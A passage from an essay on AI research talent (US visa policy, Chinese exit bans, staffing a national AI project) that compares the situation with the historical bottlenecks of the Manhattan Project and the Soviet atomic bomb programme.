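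Prosecutors step in after someone has already taken the knowledge. In 2022 and 2023, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centre software to a personal account while he was involved with two Chinese technology companies. According to the indictment, he pasted the material into a note-taking program and saved it as PDFs, and a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

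Ding's case shows that border checks can do little to stop explicit knowledge from leaving a country, since he didn't need to carry anything through an airport. It's unclear from the case how much the files would have helped a Chinese lab, which would still have needed people who could run such a data centre.

Prosecutions can also drive away people who have done nothing wrong. Sheehan and Zhuang recount a series of high-profile indictments of Chinese researchers in the United States, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the American government. Yet most researchers in the Carnegie sample stayed through these cases, years of visa trouble and the pandemic. Any effect of such pressure is probably larger on students who haven't yet moved and have no job or home in America to give up.

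### Chinese invitations and exit bans

China has tried to make it easier for researchers to enter the country and harder for them to leave. Its K visa, available since October 2025, lets young foreigners with science or technology backgrounds apply without an invitation from a Chinese employer. The visa reduces paperwork but doesn't provide a job or access to a computing cluster. Its most obvious users would be people the United States has turned away, but many of the AI researchers China most wants are Chinese citizens, who don't need a visa to return.

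China's restrictions on leaving are more unusual. Bloomberg reported that officials had limited foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, since early 2026 (cited in InternetUA, *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям*, 2026). China had long imposed similar limits on university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state companies (정, *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*, 2026).

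Chinese rules that took effect on September 15, 2026 allow exit bans on citizens whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). RYT9's *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง ขู่ระงับพลเมืองออกนอกประเทศสกัดเทคโนโลยีรั่วไหล* relays a Kyodo report that the commerce ministry and other agencies can order bans, and that the rules also cover Chinese employees of foreign companies. Kyodo reported that it was unclear how officials would enforce the rules. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) lists engineers, founders and specialists among the people authorities can stop from leaving.

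Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to leave China, even for short trips. An executive traveling on business has a strong reason to come back if a relative must stay in China. Officials had become more worried about losing technology and people after Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company, for $2 billion. Beijing eventually ordered Meta to undo the deal.

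It is too early to measure the rules' effects. According to Bloomberg, one likely drawback is that ambitious specialists may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving for good. Some might leave while they are young because they expect to need permission later.

The policy is also hard to reconcile with how openly Chinese labs share their work. DeepSeek publishes detailed papers and Moonshot releases its weights, so anyone can study much of what their engineers found. Holding back the engineers makes sense if officials think the engineers' tacit knowledge matters, or if they mainly want to stop American labs from hiring them.

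### Controlling people and controlling chips

| | Advanced chips | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| What can officials count? | Units made, sold and installed | Jobs, degrees and papers, but hardly skill |
| What can a border officer stop? | A shipment, if the officer finds it | The traveller, but not a call or a file |
| Who has the use of it after an exit ban? | The exporting country, or another buyer | The home country, for as long as the person will work |
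| Who has the use of it after an entry ban? | The seller's country, or another buyer | The home country or a third country |
| Main cost to the state imposing the limit | Lost sales, and a rival with more reason to make its own | Fewer recruits and returnees |

American export controls keep chips out of Chinese data centres, but refusing a visa to a Chinese researcher may have the opposite effect, because the researcher remains available to Chinese labs. China's exit bans are more like export controls, since they keep a scarce input at home.

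But people, unlike chips, respond to the rules. In a hypothetical case, 60 senior researchers a year would leave China without restrictions and 120 would return from abroad. An exit ban stops 50 of the 60 from leaving. By headcount, China gains only if the ban causes fewer than 50 others to stay abroad or, among younger researchers, to leave early. Beijing may reasonably care more about keeping a few people like Liang than about losing a larger number of recent graduates. Even so, officials can't force researchers to have good ideas, and those forbidden to attend conferences or work abroad may learn less.

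Turning away students also takes longer to have an effect than export controls, which can stop a shipment next month. American labs already employ experienced people, so the immediate effect on them is small, but the supply of senior researchers falls several years later. By then, students turned away in 2026 may have trained in China and have no reason to move.

### Who could join one national project?

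Some proposals would gather the best researchers in a single government effort. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI as capable as humans. The proposal dealt mainly with funding, long contracts and priority access to supplies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site under government direction. The Genesis Mission, which Trump announced in November 2025 and compared with the Manhattan Project, is more modest: it links the Energy Department's laboratories, computers and data with private partners, and leaves companies' researchers where they are.

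A secret project would need people with security clearances, which the United States ordinarily gives only to citizens. Foreigners can sometimes get limited access to classified information, but not at the highest levels. In the 2019 NeurIPS sample, only 31% of researchers at US institutions had taken their first degree in the United States. If all of them are citizens, and a fraction *n* of the others have become citizens since arriving, then the share who could apply is

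0.31 + 0.69*n*.

No count of leading researchers' citizenship provides a value for *n*, so the table shows results for three possible values. The last column assumes that half of those eligible would both pass the checks and agree to join.

| Foreign-educated researchers who are now citizens | Eligible to apply | Available to the project |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48% | 24% |
| 50% | 66% | 33% |
| 75% | 83% | 41% |

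The estimate is crude because some foreigners take their first degree in America and some Americans study abroad. The sample is also seven years old, and by 2022 a larger share of researchers at US institutions had Chinese first degrees. Even so, a project of a few hundred people could fill its posts from a quarter of the country's AI researchers, if that quarter included the right people. But a lab's most valuable teams probably include both citizens and non-citizens, and leaving out the one person who knows why a training run keeps failing could do more harm than one would expect from the number of people excluded.

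Relatives abroad can be an obstacle as well as citizenship, because American investigators consider whether a foreign government could use them to put pressure on an applicant. Beijing's new controls on families apply to executives in China, but they show that it can restrict the relatives of people who matter to it. Government pay is also far below what the labs offer, although a project could avoid that problem by hiring the labs as contractors and letting their employees keep their shares.

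Officials could reduce the problem by keeping most of the work unclassified or by changing the rules on clearances. Either would take much less time than building a chip factory, but would let more people see the project's secrets. A fully closed project would protect its methods better, but fewer people would be able to improve them.

China would have less access to foreign talent, but it would find it easier to staff such a project with its own citizens. Of the researchers on DeepSeek's papers whose careers are known, more than half have worked or studied only at Chinese institutions, and some of the company's leading specialists already need official permission to travel.

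## What did the Manhattan Project run short of?

Proposals for a national AI effort often take as their model the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, mostly between late 1942 and the summer of 1945. Most of the project's money went on factories that made fissile material for the bombs, though popular histories concentrate on the famous scientists at Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico that designed them.

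### Why the material was hard to make

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which can split others. If every fission causes two more, about 80 doublings are enough to split a kilogram of uranium. Only fissile material can sustain such a fast reaction, and the fissile isotope, uranium-235, makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which hinders the reaction.

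The two isotopes (forms of an element with different numbers of neutrons) are chemically identical, so engineers have to separate them using a tiny difference in weight. One pass through most machines achieves very little, and the uranium has to go through many. The American plants eventually produced uranium that was 84% uranium-235 on average. Even with no losses, a kilogram of it needed all the uranium-235 in

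0.84 / 0.0072 = 117 kilograms of natural uranium.

Plutonium offered another route. Uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a reactor and turns into plutonium within days, and chemists can separate the two because they are different elements. But a ton of reactor fuel yielded only 225 grams of plutonium, the historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *The Manhattan Project*. The used fuel was also so radioactive that operators had to process it by remote control.

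### Where the money and workers went

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists spending to the end of 1945. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) splits that spending into plant (probably construction and other one-off costs) and daily operations.

| | Cost | Share of total | Part spent on plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly enriched uranium) | $1,188 million | 63% | 74% |
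| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | $390 million | 21% | 87% |
| Special materials, mostly uranium | $103 million | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | $74 million | 4% | 50% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% | 91% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% | 61% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% | 59% |
| Total | $1,890 million | 100% | 73% |

Wellerstein argues from these figures that the bomb was more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, similarly told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

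*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945, although the workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. The total is much larger than the peak because people kept leaving. Construction lost an average of 20% of its workers a month at Hanford and 17% at Oak Ridge. Turnover among the people who ran the Oak Ridge plants was much lower, at 6.6% a month. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) calculates that the project used around 220,000 person-years of labour, so the average worker stayed about five and a half months.

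Today's AI build-out is similar in scale to the Manhattan Project. Ord puts the project's peak spending, in 1944, at about 0.4% of American output, which would now be roughly $130 billion a year. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 and Anthropic's annualized third-quarter compute spending add up to about $90 billion. Google DeepMind had nearly as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, so including it would probably make up the difference, though much of this compute serves customers. Ord also cites an estimate that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists worked on the bomb, or 43 to 72 per million Americans at the time. The 20,900 researchers and engineers Zeki tracks at ten AI companies would be about 61 per million Americans today, but some of them work outside the United States.

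### DuPont and the reactor that shut down

In Chicago on December 2, 1942, a team led by the physicist Enrico Fermi achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Their reactor initially produced half a watt. Each reactor at Hanford was supposed to produce 250 million watts, 500 million times as much. Engineers also had to scale up the chemical process for extracting plutonium about a billionfold.

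General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the project, wanted the chemical company DuPont to do this work. DuPont was reluctant. It thought plutonium could be mass-produced by 1945 at the earliest, and that even this was unlikely. The company eventually agreed to work for its costs plus one dollar, because it was still sensitive to charges of profiteering in the First World War, according to the US Department of Energy's official history (2010). It also promised to leave the bomb business afterwards and gave its patents to the government.

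DuPont needed the Chicago scientists' continued help as well as their results. Its engineers first favoured cooling the reactors with helium, but Crawford Greenewalt, who coordinated the work for DuPont, concluded that the scientists' water-cooled design was better. The company also lacked the expertise to run its pilot plant at Oak Ridge, so it asked the scientists to operate it. Some of them complained that their laboratory was turning into a DuPont subsidiary.

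Tests at the Oak Ridge pilot plant soon showed that the bismuth compound DuPont had chosen to extract plutonium was unsuitable for the later step of concentrating it. An alternative that the chemist Glenn Seaborg had originally preferred worked well, and DuPont used it for that step at Hanford.

DuPont's most valuable contribution may have been a margin for error. The original reactor design had 1,500 fuel channels. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, Babcock, a DuPont chemist, recalls that he and a colleague, George Graves, warned the company's manufacturing director that the reactor would probably not reach full power. They proposed 2,004 channels. DuPont had to act quickly because the manufacturer was about to ship the shielding blocks that the fuel would pass through. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says some scientists thought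 the company was being too cautious.

The first Hanford reactor started on September 26, 1944, and shut down the next day. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Control Room*, Greenewalt recalls plotting its output and recognizing the pattern of radioactive decay. The physicist John Wheeler then worked out that fission was producing iodine, which decayed into xenon-135, and that the xenon was absorbing the neutrons needed for the chain reaction. Wheeler had worried about something like this beforehand, but no one had predicted how strong the effect would be. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons about 70 times as readily as any other substance then known.

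Adding more fuel solved the problem. Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up* reports that the reactor reached steady output with about 1,950 channels in use, so the original 1,500 would not have been enough. Workers removed the first irradiated fuel on Christmas Day, and Los Alamos received its first Hanford plutonium in February 1945 (Morgan 2021, *The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels*).

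*Notes on Hanford reactor start up* credits a different DuPont engineer, Hood Worthington, with the extra channels, and says a one-third margin was normal in chemical engineering at the time. If so, organizational know-how helped save the project. DuPont's engineers didn't need to know about xenon, because they knew from experience that new plants rarely perform as calculated.

### Operators and unfinished plants at Oak Ridge

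Oak Ridge shows what could happen without such preparation. To save time, Groves skipped pilot plants and had its enrichment plants built at full size. The electromagnetic plant, Y-12, sent a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bent the path of the lighter atoms slightly more. Copper for the magnets was scarce, so the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury instead.

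Trained people were harder to replace. The plant's operator hired and trained almost 5,000 operating and maintenance staff in 1943, and the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence built prototype units partly for them to practise on. But when the first set of machines started that autumn, vacuum tanks leaked, welds failed and operators made frequent mistakes. Rust and sediment in the cooling oil then short-circuited the magnets, and Groves shut the machines down in December. The second set did little better, producing about 200 grams of uranium that was 12% uranium-235 by the end of February 1944.

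Many of the operators were young women from local high schools. They watched dials and adjusted controls without knowing that they were separating uranium. Engineers had turned part of a physicist's skill into instructions that a newcomer could follow, so the project could train thousands of operators even though it couldn't find thousands more physicists. By spring 1945, Y-12 needed almost 22,000 workers.

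The gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, was the most expensive in the project. It was designed to pump uranium gas through porous barriers that let the lighter atoms through slightly faster, but for a long time nobody could make a good enough barrier. Groves had already decided in 1943 that K-25 would only partly enrich the uranium and that Y-12 would finish the enrichment.

The navy helped, though President Roosevelt had excluded it from the project. Navy physicist Philip Abelson had been separating uranium by thermal diffusion, which uses tall columns that are hot on one side and cold on the other. Senior officials had heard about the work in 1942 but thought it would take too long to contribute much. Groves wasn't up to date on it until Oppenheimer wrote to him in April 1944. Groves then gave a contractor ninety days to start up a plant with 2,142 columns, compared with 100 at the plant Abelson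 was building. The new plant could take its steam from K-25's power station.

The project ended up running its three enrichment plants in sequence:

| Plant | Uranium-235 going in | Uranium-235 coming out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-50 (thermal diffusion) | 0.72% | 0.86% | $16 million |
| K-25 (gaseous diffusion) | 0.86% | 23% | $512 million |
| Y-12 (electromagnetic) | 23% | 84% | $478 million |

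S-50 put 19% more uranium-235 into every kilogram that went on to K-25. If the later plants handled the same weight of uranium and recovered the same fraction of the uranium-235, final output would also rise by 19%. S-50 accounted for less than 1% of the project's costs, but it could make a large difference because more expensive plants needed better feed.

Electricity was probably less scarce than some histories suggest. The Department of Energy says Oak Ridge was using a seventh of all the power produced in the United States by the end of the war. But Wellerstein cites the physicist Cameron Reed, who searched the original records and found a share of about 0.9%.

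### The plutonium gun that wouldn't work

Los Alamos at first planned to use a gun in both types of bomb. Explosives would fire one piece of fissile material down a barrel into another, and together the pieces would be large enough to explode. If a stray neutron starts the reaction too early, the pieces heat up and blow apart before much of the material has split, causing a weak explosion called a fizzle.

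Early plutonium samples came from particle accelerators and were fairly pure. Inside a reactor, some plutonium-239 absorbs an extra neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which gives off neutrons by itself. Seaborg had warned of this, and in 1944 the physicist Emilio Segrè's group tested plutonium from the Oak Ridge pilot reactor and found too many stray neutrons for any practical gun-type bomb. On July 17, Los Alamos stopped work on the plutonium gun. Hanford's reactors were nearly ready, but nobody knew how to make a bomb from their plutonium.

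The only alternative was implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it to about twice its normal density. The explosives have to go off at almost the same time, or they squeeze the ball out of shape. Los Alamos had given the idea a low priority because the gun seemed much simpler. Seth Neddermeyer, the physicist who led the early tests, had struggled to get an even implosion. In late 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann had suggested that a much faster implosion would be more even and would need less plutonium. But many of the important concepts were still unknown in spring 1944, according to *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System* (2021).

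Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around the problem that summer. One new division, under Robert Bacher, designed the bomb and ran implosion experiments, and another, under the chemist George Kistiakowsky, developed the explosives. *The Taming of Plutonium* (2021) explains that metallurgists who had been working on purifying plutonium now had to make precise, stable shapes from it. According to *Implosion becomes the key to the 'gadget'*, Kistiakowsky jokingly forecast that the test would fail late in the year and that "Kistiakowsky goes nuts and is locked up".

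The scientists also tried to make the best use of scarce plutonium. Hanford removed fuel from its reactors after only 90 to 120 days to limit the amount of plutonium-240, according to *The atomic bomb* (2026). Another team had a 200-ton steel container made to catch the plutonium if the first test fizzled. The test went ahead without the container on July 16, 1945, and the bomb exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT.

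More plutonium would not have solved the implosion problem in 1944. Ord thinks the implosion bomb probably wouldn't have been ready in time without von Neumann, Kistiakowsky and the physicist Edward Teller. He also suggests it may have been lucky that nobody foresaw the problem earlier, since the government might otherwise have given up on plutonium before building Hanford.

### Recruiting scientists and limiting what they knew

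Oppenheimer spent the first three months of 1943 travelling the country to recruit scientists, many of whom were already doing war work such as radar. Groves had planned to make Los Alamos a military laboratory, but Bacher and Isidor Rabi, another leading physicist, objected. Oppenheimer got a written promise that the laboratory would remain civilian for the time being. Bacher then joined, on condition that he could leave if it became military, which it never did.

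Many of the best scientists were refugees from Europe. Fermi had left Italy because he feared for his Jewish wife. Leo Szilard, who had first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, was from Hungary, as were von Neumann and Teller. Britain sent a group of scientists to Los Alamos around the start of 1944. The group included Rudolf Peierls, a refugee who took Teller's place in the theory group, and Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union.

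British knowledge had already helped. American researchers spent two years considering only a bomb that used slow neutrons, which would have fizzled, until the British told them it needed fast ones. A British report that a bomb was feasible then sat in the files of Lyman Briggs, the head of the early American programme. The physicist Mark Oliphant came from Britain in the summer of 1941 to find out why nobody had responded, and persuaded Lawrence and others to press for a much larger effort.

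Wellerstein notes that Los Alamos had roughly equal numbers of physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers. The total number of scientists there is uncertain. Ord cites an estimate that between a third and a half of the project's scientists, or 2,000 to 5,000 people, worked at Los Alamos, but the site had only a little over 2,500 workers of all kinds at the end of the war. The higher figures are possible only if they include many people who left before then.

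Groves restricted what each person could know, a policy called compartmentalization that he considered "the very heart of security". Most workers at Oak Ridge did not know what they were making. Szilard openly opposed the policy, and Groves thought he might be an enemy agent. Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let scientists inside Los Alamos exchange ideas freely, in return for isolating the whole laboratory. That free exchange mattered in 1944, when physicists, chemists and explosives experts had to work together on implosion.

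Secrecy also made it easier for one part of the government to overlook what another had learned, as Groves did with the navy's work on thermal diffusion. But as the Department of Energy points out, it let him make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics, as long as the White House supported him.

### What would have produced a bomb sooner?

The date of the first bomb depended on which route finished first, and each route needed both material and a working design:

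first bomb = min[max(*U*, *G*), max(*P*, *I*)],

where *U* is the date when there was enough enriched uranium, *G* the date when the gun design was ready, *P* the date when there was enough plutonium, and *I* the date when the implosion design was ready. Ord reports that the project finished its first bomb of each type within three days of each other.

For the uranium bomb, the shortage was clearly material. Tests in late 1944 had settled most doubts about the gun, but Oak Ridge didn't produce enough uranium for a bomb until the following summer. More designers would have gained nothing. If the uranium accumulated steadily over the last six months, 10% more output would have brought the bomb forward by

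6 − 6/1.1 = 0.55 months,

or about 17 days. On the same assumption, building S-50 earlier would have saved at most a month.

Plutonium supply and the implosion design both limited how soon the plutonium bomb could be ready. Los Alamos expected to have enough plutonium by the middle of 1945, and it tested the implosion design in July. Speeding up only one would have meant waiting for the other. The invented lab with 5,000 chips and exactly 50 researchers was in a similar position, because it could run more experiments only if it got more of both.

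Starting earlier might have saved more time. Ord counts three years in which the government made only a minor commitment, followed by three in which it spent over a hundred times as much. A full effort from the autumn of 1941 might have produced a bomb up to a year sooner. But it would have begun before Fermi's reactor worked, so some of that year would have gone to research that more construction workers couldn't speed up.

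Better enrichment technology might have saved as much. Teller believed that a bad choice of enrichment method in 1942 cost the project more than half a billion dollars and delayed it by about a year, according to Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age*. The project cancelled its centrifuge work that November. After the war, small teams used existing engineering techniques to build working centrifuges, which Ord estimates were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. He thinks the wartime engineers settled on a basic design too soon. But British and Soviet teams failed with centrifuges too, so it isn't clear that Groves could have fixed the problem by hiring more people.

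Historians who name different shortages are often answering different questions. Wellerstein calls fissile material a "key chokepoint" because no country can build a bomb without it. He also finds it plausible that Groves was the project's most indispensable person. Ord calls scientists "a tightly constrained resource", although all the scientific work accounted for only 8% of the cost. Goldberg (1995) argues in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw the scientists' work as one of many critical components. Even if all of these inputs were indispensable, we still wouldn't know which one the project most needed more of.

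We can't infer what the project ran short of from the cost shares either. Fissile material was expensive and was the bottleneck for the uranium bomb, but its cost was high partly because Groves paid for several ways of making it at once. He had top priority for supplies and enough money to buy more of anything that was for sale. In 1944 he was often waiting for things he couldn't simply order, such as a working barrier for K-25 or a way to make plutonium implode evenly.

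Much of the money was therefore spent because no one knew which methods would work. The heavy water plants, for example, cost $27 million and were mainly a backup in case graphite didn't work in the Hanford reactors. Hanford and Los Alamos together cost $464 million, about a quarter of the total. A country that already knew how to make a plutonium bomb could have skipped most of the other spending, except on raw uranium and graphite.

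## What held back the Soviet bomb programme, and what did spies and German specialists supply?

In June 1945, a month before the first atomic test, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch of the American plutonium bomb, along with its measurements and a detailed description, according to The Independent. The Soviet Union did not test its copy, RDS-1, until August 29, 1949. It spent most of the four years in between obtaining uranium and turning it into plutonium.

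### Three years at low priority

Soviet physicists were close to the front of the field before the war. In 1940, two students of the Leningrad physicist Igor Kurchatov discovered spontaneous fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits without being hit by a neutron. The historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that two other physicists, Yuli Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of fissile material. They relied on a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published openly in Britain. The German invasion that June ended the work before they could publish.

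That October, a Soviet agent in London sent Moscow the British report that a bomb was feasible. Nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered uranium research to resume only in September 1942, and Kurchatov took charge early the next year.

Kurchatov had very little to work with. His new laboratory in Moscow started with 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes and ten apartments (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025, *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*). In July 1943 he asked for 100 tons of uranium by the end of 1945. Soviet mines produced 2 tons of concentrate in 1944 and 7 tons in 1945 (Chernyshev, 2025, *Role of Academy of Sciences in Atomic Project*). The government ordered 500 kilograms of uranium metal for 1944, but the first kilogram came only that autumn (Oleynikov,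 2000, *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*).

In September 1944, after studying 3,000 pages of new intelligence, Kurchatov complained to Beria that the situation was still "completely unsatisfactory", especially for raw materials and isotope separation. Beria took over the programme that December. Even so, in May 1945 he and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more people. The bombing of Hiroshima changed the scale of the effort. Two weeks later, Stalin set up a special committee under Beria with power over the whole economy, and in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense.

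Chernyshev, who works at the laboratory that designed the Soviet bomb, argues that an earlier decision would hardly have helped because the country had no uranium. This is only half convincing. The country had no uranium partly because it had hardly looked for any and had not developed the deposits it knew about in Central Asia. Geologists and miners could have started there in 1943 if the government had given them priority. But the country was fighting for survival, and its best source of uranium turned out to be in Germany.

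### Where the uranium came from

In spring 1945, the secret police flew physicists in colonels' uniforms to Berlin to look for German scientists, equipment and uranium. About 40 Soviet atomic scientists eventually joined the search. Kurchatov's laboratory had fewer than 100 staff of all kinds, so Oleynikov thinks its research must have almost stopped for about two months.

The trip was worth the interruption. Khariton and a colleague found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a town called Neustadt. In all, the Soviet Union took 35 tons of uranium metal and 300 tons of uranium compounds from Germany, enough for 150 to 200 tons of metal by Chernyshev's account. The first Soviet reactor, F-1, held 34.8 tons of metal and 12.9 tons of dioxide, which is about 88% uranium by weight. The first production reactor held another 150 tons. Together they needed

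34.8 + 0.88 × 12.9 + 150 = 196 tons of uranium.

The German stocks could therefore have supplied most or all of the uranium for both reactors. At their 1945 rate, Soviet mines would have needed 28 years to produce enough for both, even if their concentrate had been pure uranium.

Kurchatov later told Khariton that the 100 tons had saved a year, according to Khariton's account to Holloway, but Chernyshev quotes Kurchatov as saying "several years". A year is more plausible, because in 1946 Soviet geologists found large uranium deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in the Soviet zone of Germany. The Jáchymov mine, across the border in Czechoslovakia, supplied some more. About 73% of the natural uranium the Soviet Union had accumulated by 1949 came from Germany and Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union also searched at home, in Central Asia and other regions, and recruited mountaineers to help.

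Most of this ore was poor. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, says that Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2% uranium, while the best ore under Western control contained 50% or more. A ton of uranium could therefore require 25 to 50 times as much ore. The Soviet Union made up for this with labour. Official figures for 1951 show more than 600,000 people in the programme, nearly five times the Manhattan Project's peak. About 200,000 mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany, and more than 100,000 prospected or mined in the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 worked in construction, which leaves about 100,000 for the laboratories and plants. Chernyshev's total for the same year is only 63,208, presumably because it excludes the miners and builders.

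Many of these people had no choice. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* describes a secret system of Special Assignment Camps created for the project. The authorities filled them with Soviet prisoners of war and civilians who had survived forced labour in Germany, because Soviet law treated surrender and work for the enemy as crimes. Forced labour was part of the programme's management from the beginning. The secret police had put uranium under the directorate that supplied prisoners to mines and metal works. The first head of its uranium research institute had run the Norilsk nickel works, where many convicts died.

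### Graphite, metal and a reactor that kept stopping

Kurchatov chose plutonium as his main route in 1943, after learning from intelligence that Fermi's reactor had worked. Either graphite or heavy water could slow the neutrons in a reactor. His colleague Abram Alikhanov favoured heavy water, but Kurchatov's studies suggested that graphite reactors could produce plutonium a year earlier.

Graphite works only if it is extremely pure, because traces of boron absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The specification allowed at most five parts per million of boron. Soviet industry had never made such pure graphite, but it eventually reduced the boron to between 1.2 and 1.7 parts per million, which is less than a kilogram in the 500 tons of graphite Kurchatov needed.

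The other difficulty was uranium metal, where Nikolaus Riehl made the clearest contribution of any foreign specialist. He had run uranium production for the German company Auergesellschaft. German scientists never achieved a chain reaction, but Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* notes that they had experience of making and casting the metal. Riehl and several colleagues moved to the Soviet Union in 1945 and set up production at Elektrostal, east of Moscow. Within about two years of making its first kilogram, the Soviet Union had enough metal for F-1. Some of it may have been finished German metal, but the plant also had to supply the much larger production reactor. After the 1949 test, Riehl was the only German to be made a Hero of Socialist Labour, the highest Soviet civilian honour.

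Kurchatov's team couldn't copy the dimensions of Fermi's reactor, because the amount of material a reactor needs depends on its purity and arrangement. Fermi had used 6 tons of metal and about 40 tons of oxides, a very different mixture from F-1's. Between August and November 1946, the team built four increasingly large trial assemblies, measured how neutrons behaved in each, and took them apart. The fifth assembly became F-1, which started on December 25, 1946, with Kurchatov at the controls.

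By then Kurchatov had already chosen the design of the production reactor, which used graphite and water cooling like those at Hanford. Some 45,000 builders worked on the plutonium complex near Chelyabinsk in the Urals. The reactor started on June 19, 1948, and reached its full power of 100 megawatts three days later. Such a reactor makes roughly a gram of plutonium per megawatt each day, so it should have produced the 6 kilograms or so needed for a bomb in

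6,000 / 100 = 60 days.

Producing the plutonium took about a year, including the time to cool the fuel and extract the plutonium from it. The extraction plant didn't open until December 1948, and the reactor kept breaking down. Holloway says the reactor had to close for a year, which fits the other dates only if it means a year of lost output rather than one continuous shutdown. At the end of 1949, more than 550 days after the reactor started, the Soviet Union had 19 kilograms of plutonium. That equals 190 days of production at full power, or about 250 if the figure leaves out the material used in the test. Some of the missing plutonium would still have been in the fuel.

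The rush to build the bomb injured plutonium workers. Hundreds received radiation doses of around 1,000 roentgens, and half of them were girls and young women.

The two programmes nevertheless took almost the same time to get from a first reactor to a bomb:

| | Manhattan Project | Soviet programme |
|---|---|---|
| First chain reaction | December 2, 1942 | December 25, 1946 |
| First large production reactor starts | September 26, 1944 | June 19, 1948 |
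| First test | July 16, 1945 | August 29, 1949 |
| From first chain reaction to production reactor | 22 months | 18 months |
| From production reactor to test | 10 months | 14 months |
| From first chain reaction to test | 31–32 months | 32 months |

The Soviet Union was four years behind the United States both when it started its first reactor, F-1, and when it tested its first bomb. The delay therefore arose before the end of 1946, while the programme lacked priority at first and uranium later. Kurchatov's original target of a test in 1947 was never realistic, since F-1 started only a week before that year began.

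### What the Soviet Union learned from Fuchs and from a book

The American government itself disclosed a good deal in August 1945, when it published an official history of the bomb by the physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report described which methods of producing fissile material had worked, so readers could avoid some of the dead ends. A Soviet publisher printed 30,000 copies of a translation in 1946 and sold them for five roubles each. But the report contained little about the plutonium bomb, as Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*.

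Spies filled that gap. Fuchs, who had worked on implosion at Los Alamos, told Moscow about the implosion design and about the spontaneous fission that had made the American plutonium gun unworkable. The spontaneous fission was new to Soviet physicists, who had not yet had any plutonium to test. Theodore Hall, a young physicist at the same laboratory, separately passed on information about implosion, which Soviet readers could compare with Fuchs's account.

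Very few people saw any of the intelligence material. Kurchatov couldn't tell most colleagues where his information came from. Some assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem, and others admired his scientific intuition. Khariton, who became chief designer at a new weapons laboratory called KB-11 in 1946, knew more, but even he could read only selected pages, according to Scientific Russia's *29 августа 1949 года испытали советскую ядерную бомбу*.

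Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov decided to copy the American bomb because they were under pressure to finish quickly. They also had personal reasons to be careful. Soviet scientists told a story, probably untrue, that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in case the test failed and later used it to hand out medals.

The Soviets still needed physicists who could tell whether the stolen material was right. Beria had suspected that the first British report was disinformation, and agents could also have introduced errors when copying measurements they didn't understand. Kurchatov compared the intelligence with Soviet results and had his physicists repeat calculations, often without telling them why. Kovalchuk and colleagues even claim that the information would have been useless without this work. They write for the institute Kurchatov founded, which has an interest in crediting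 its scientists, but his own reports on the intelligence support the general point.

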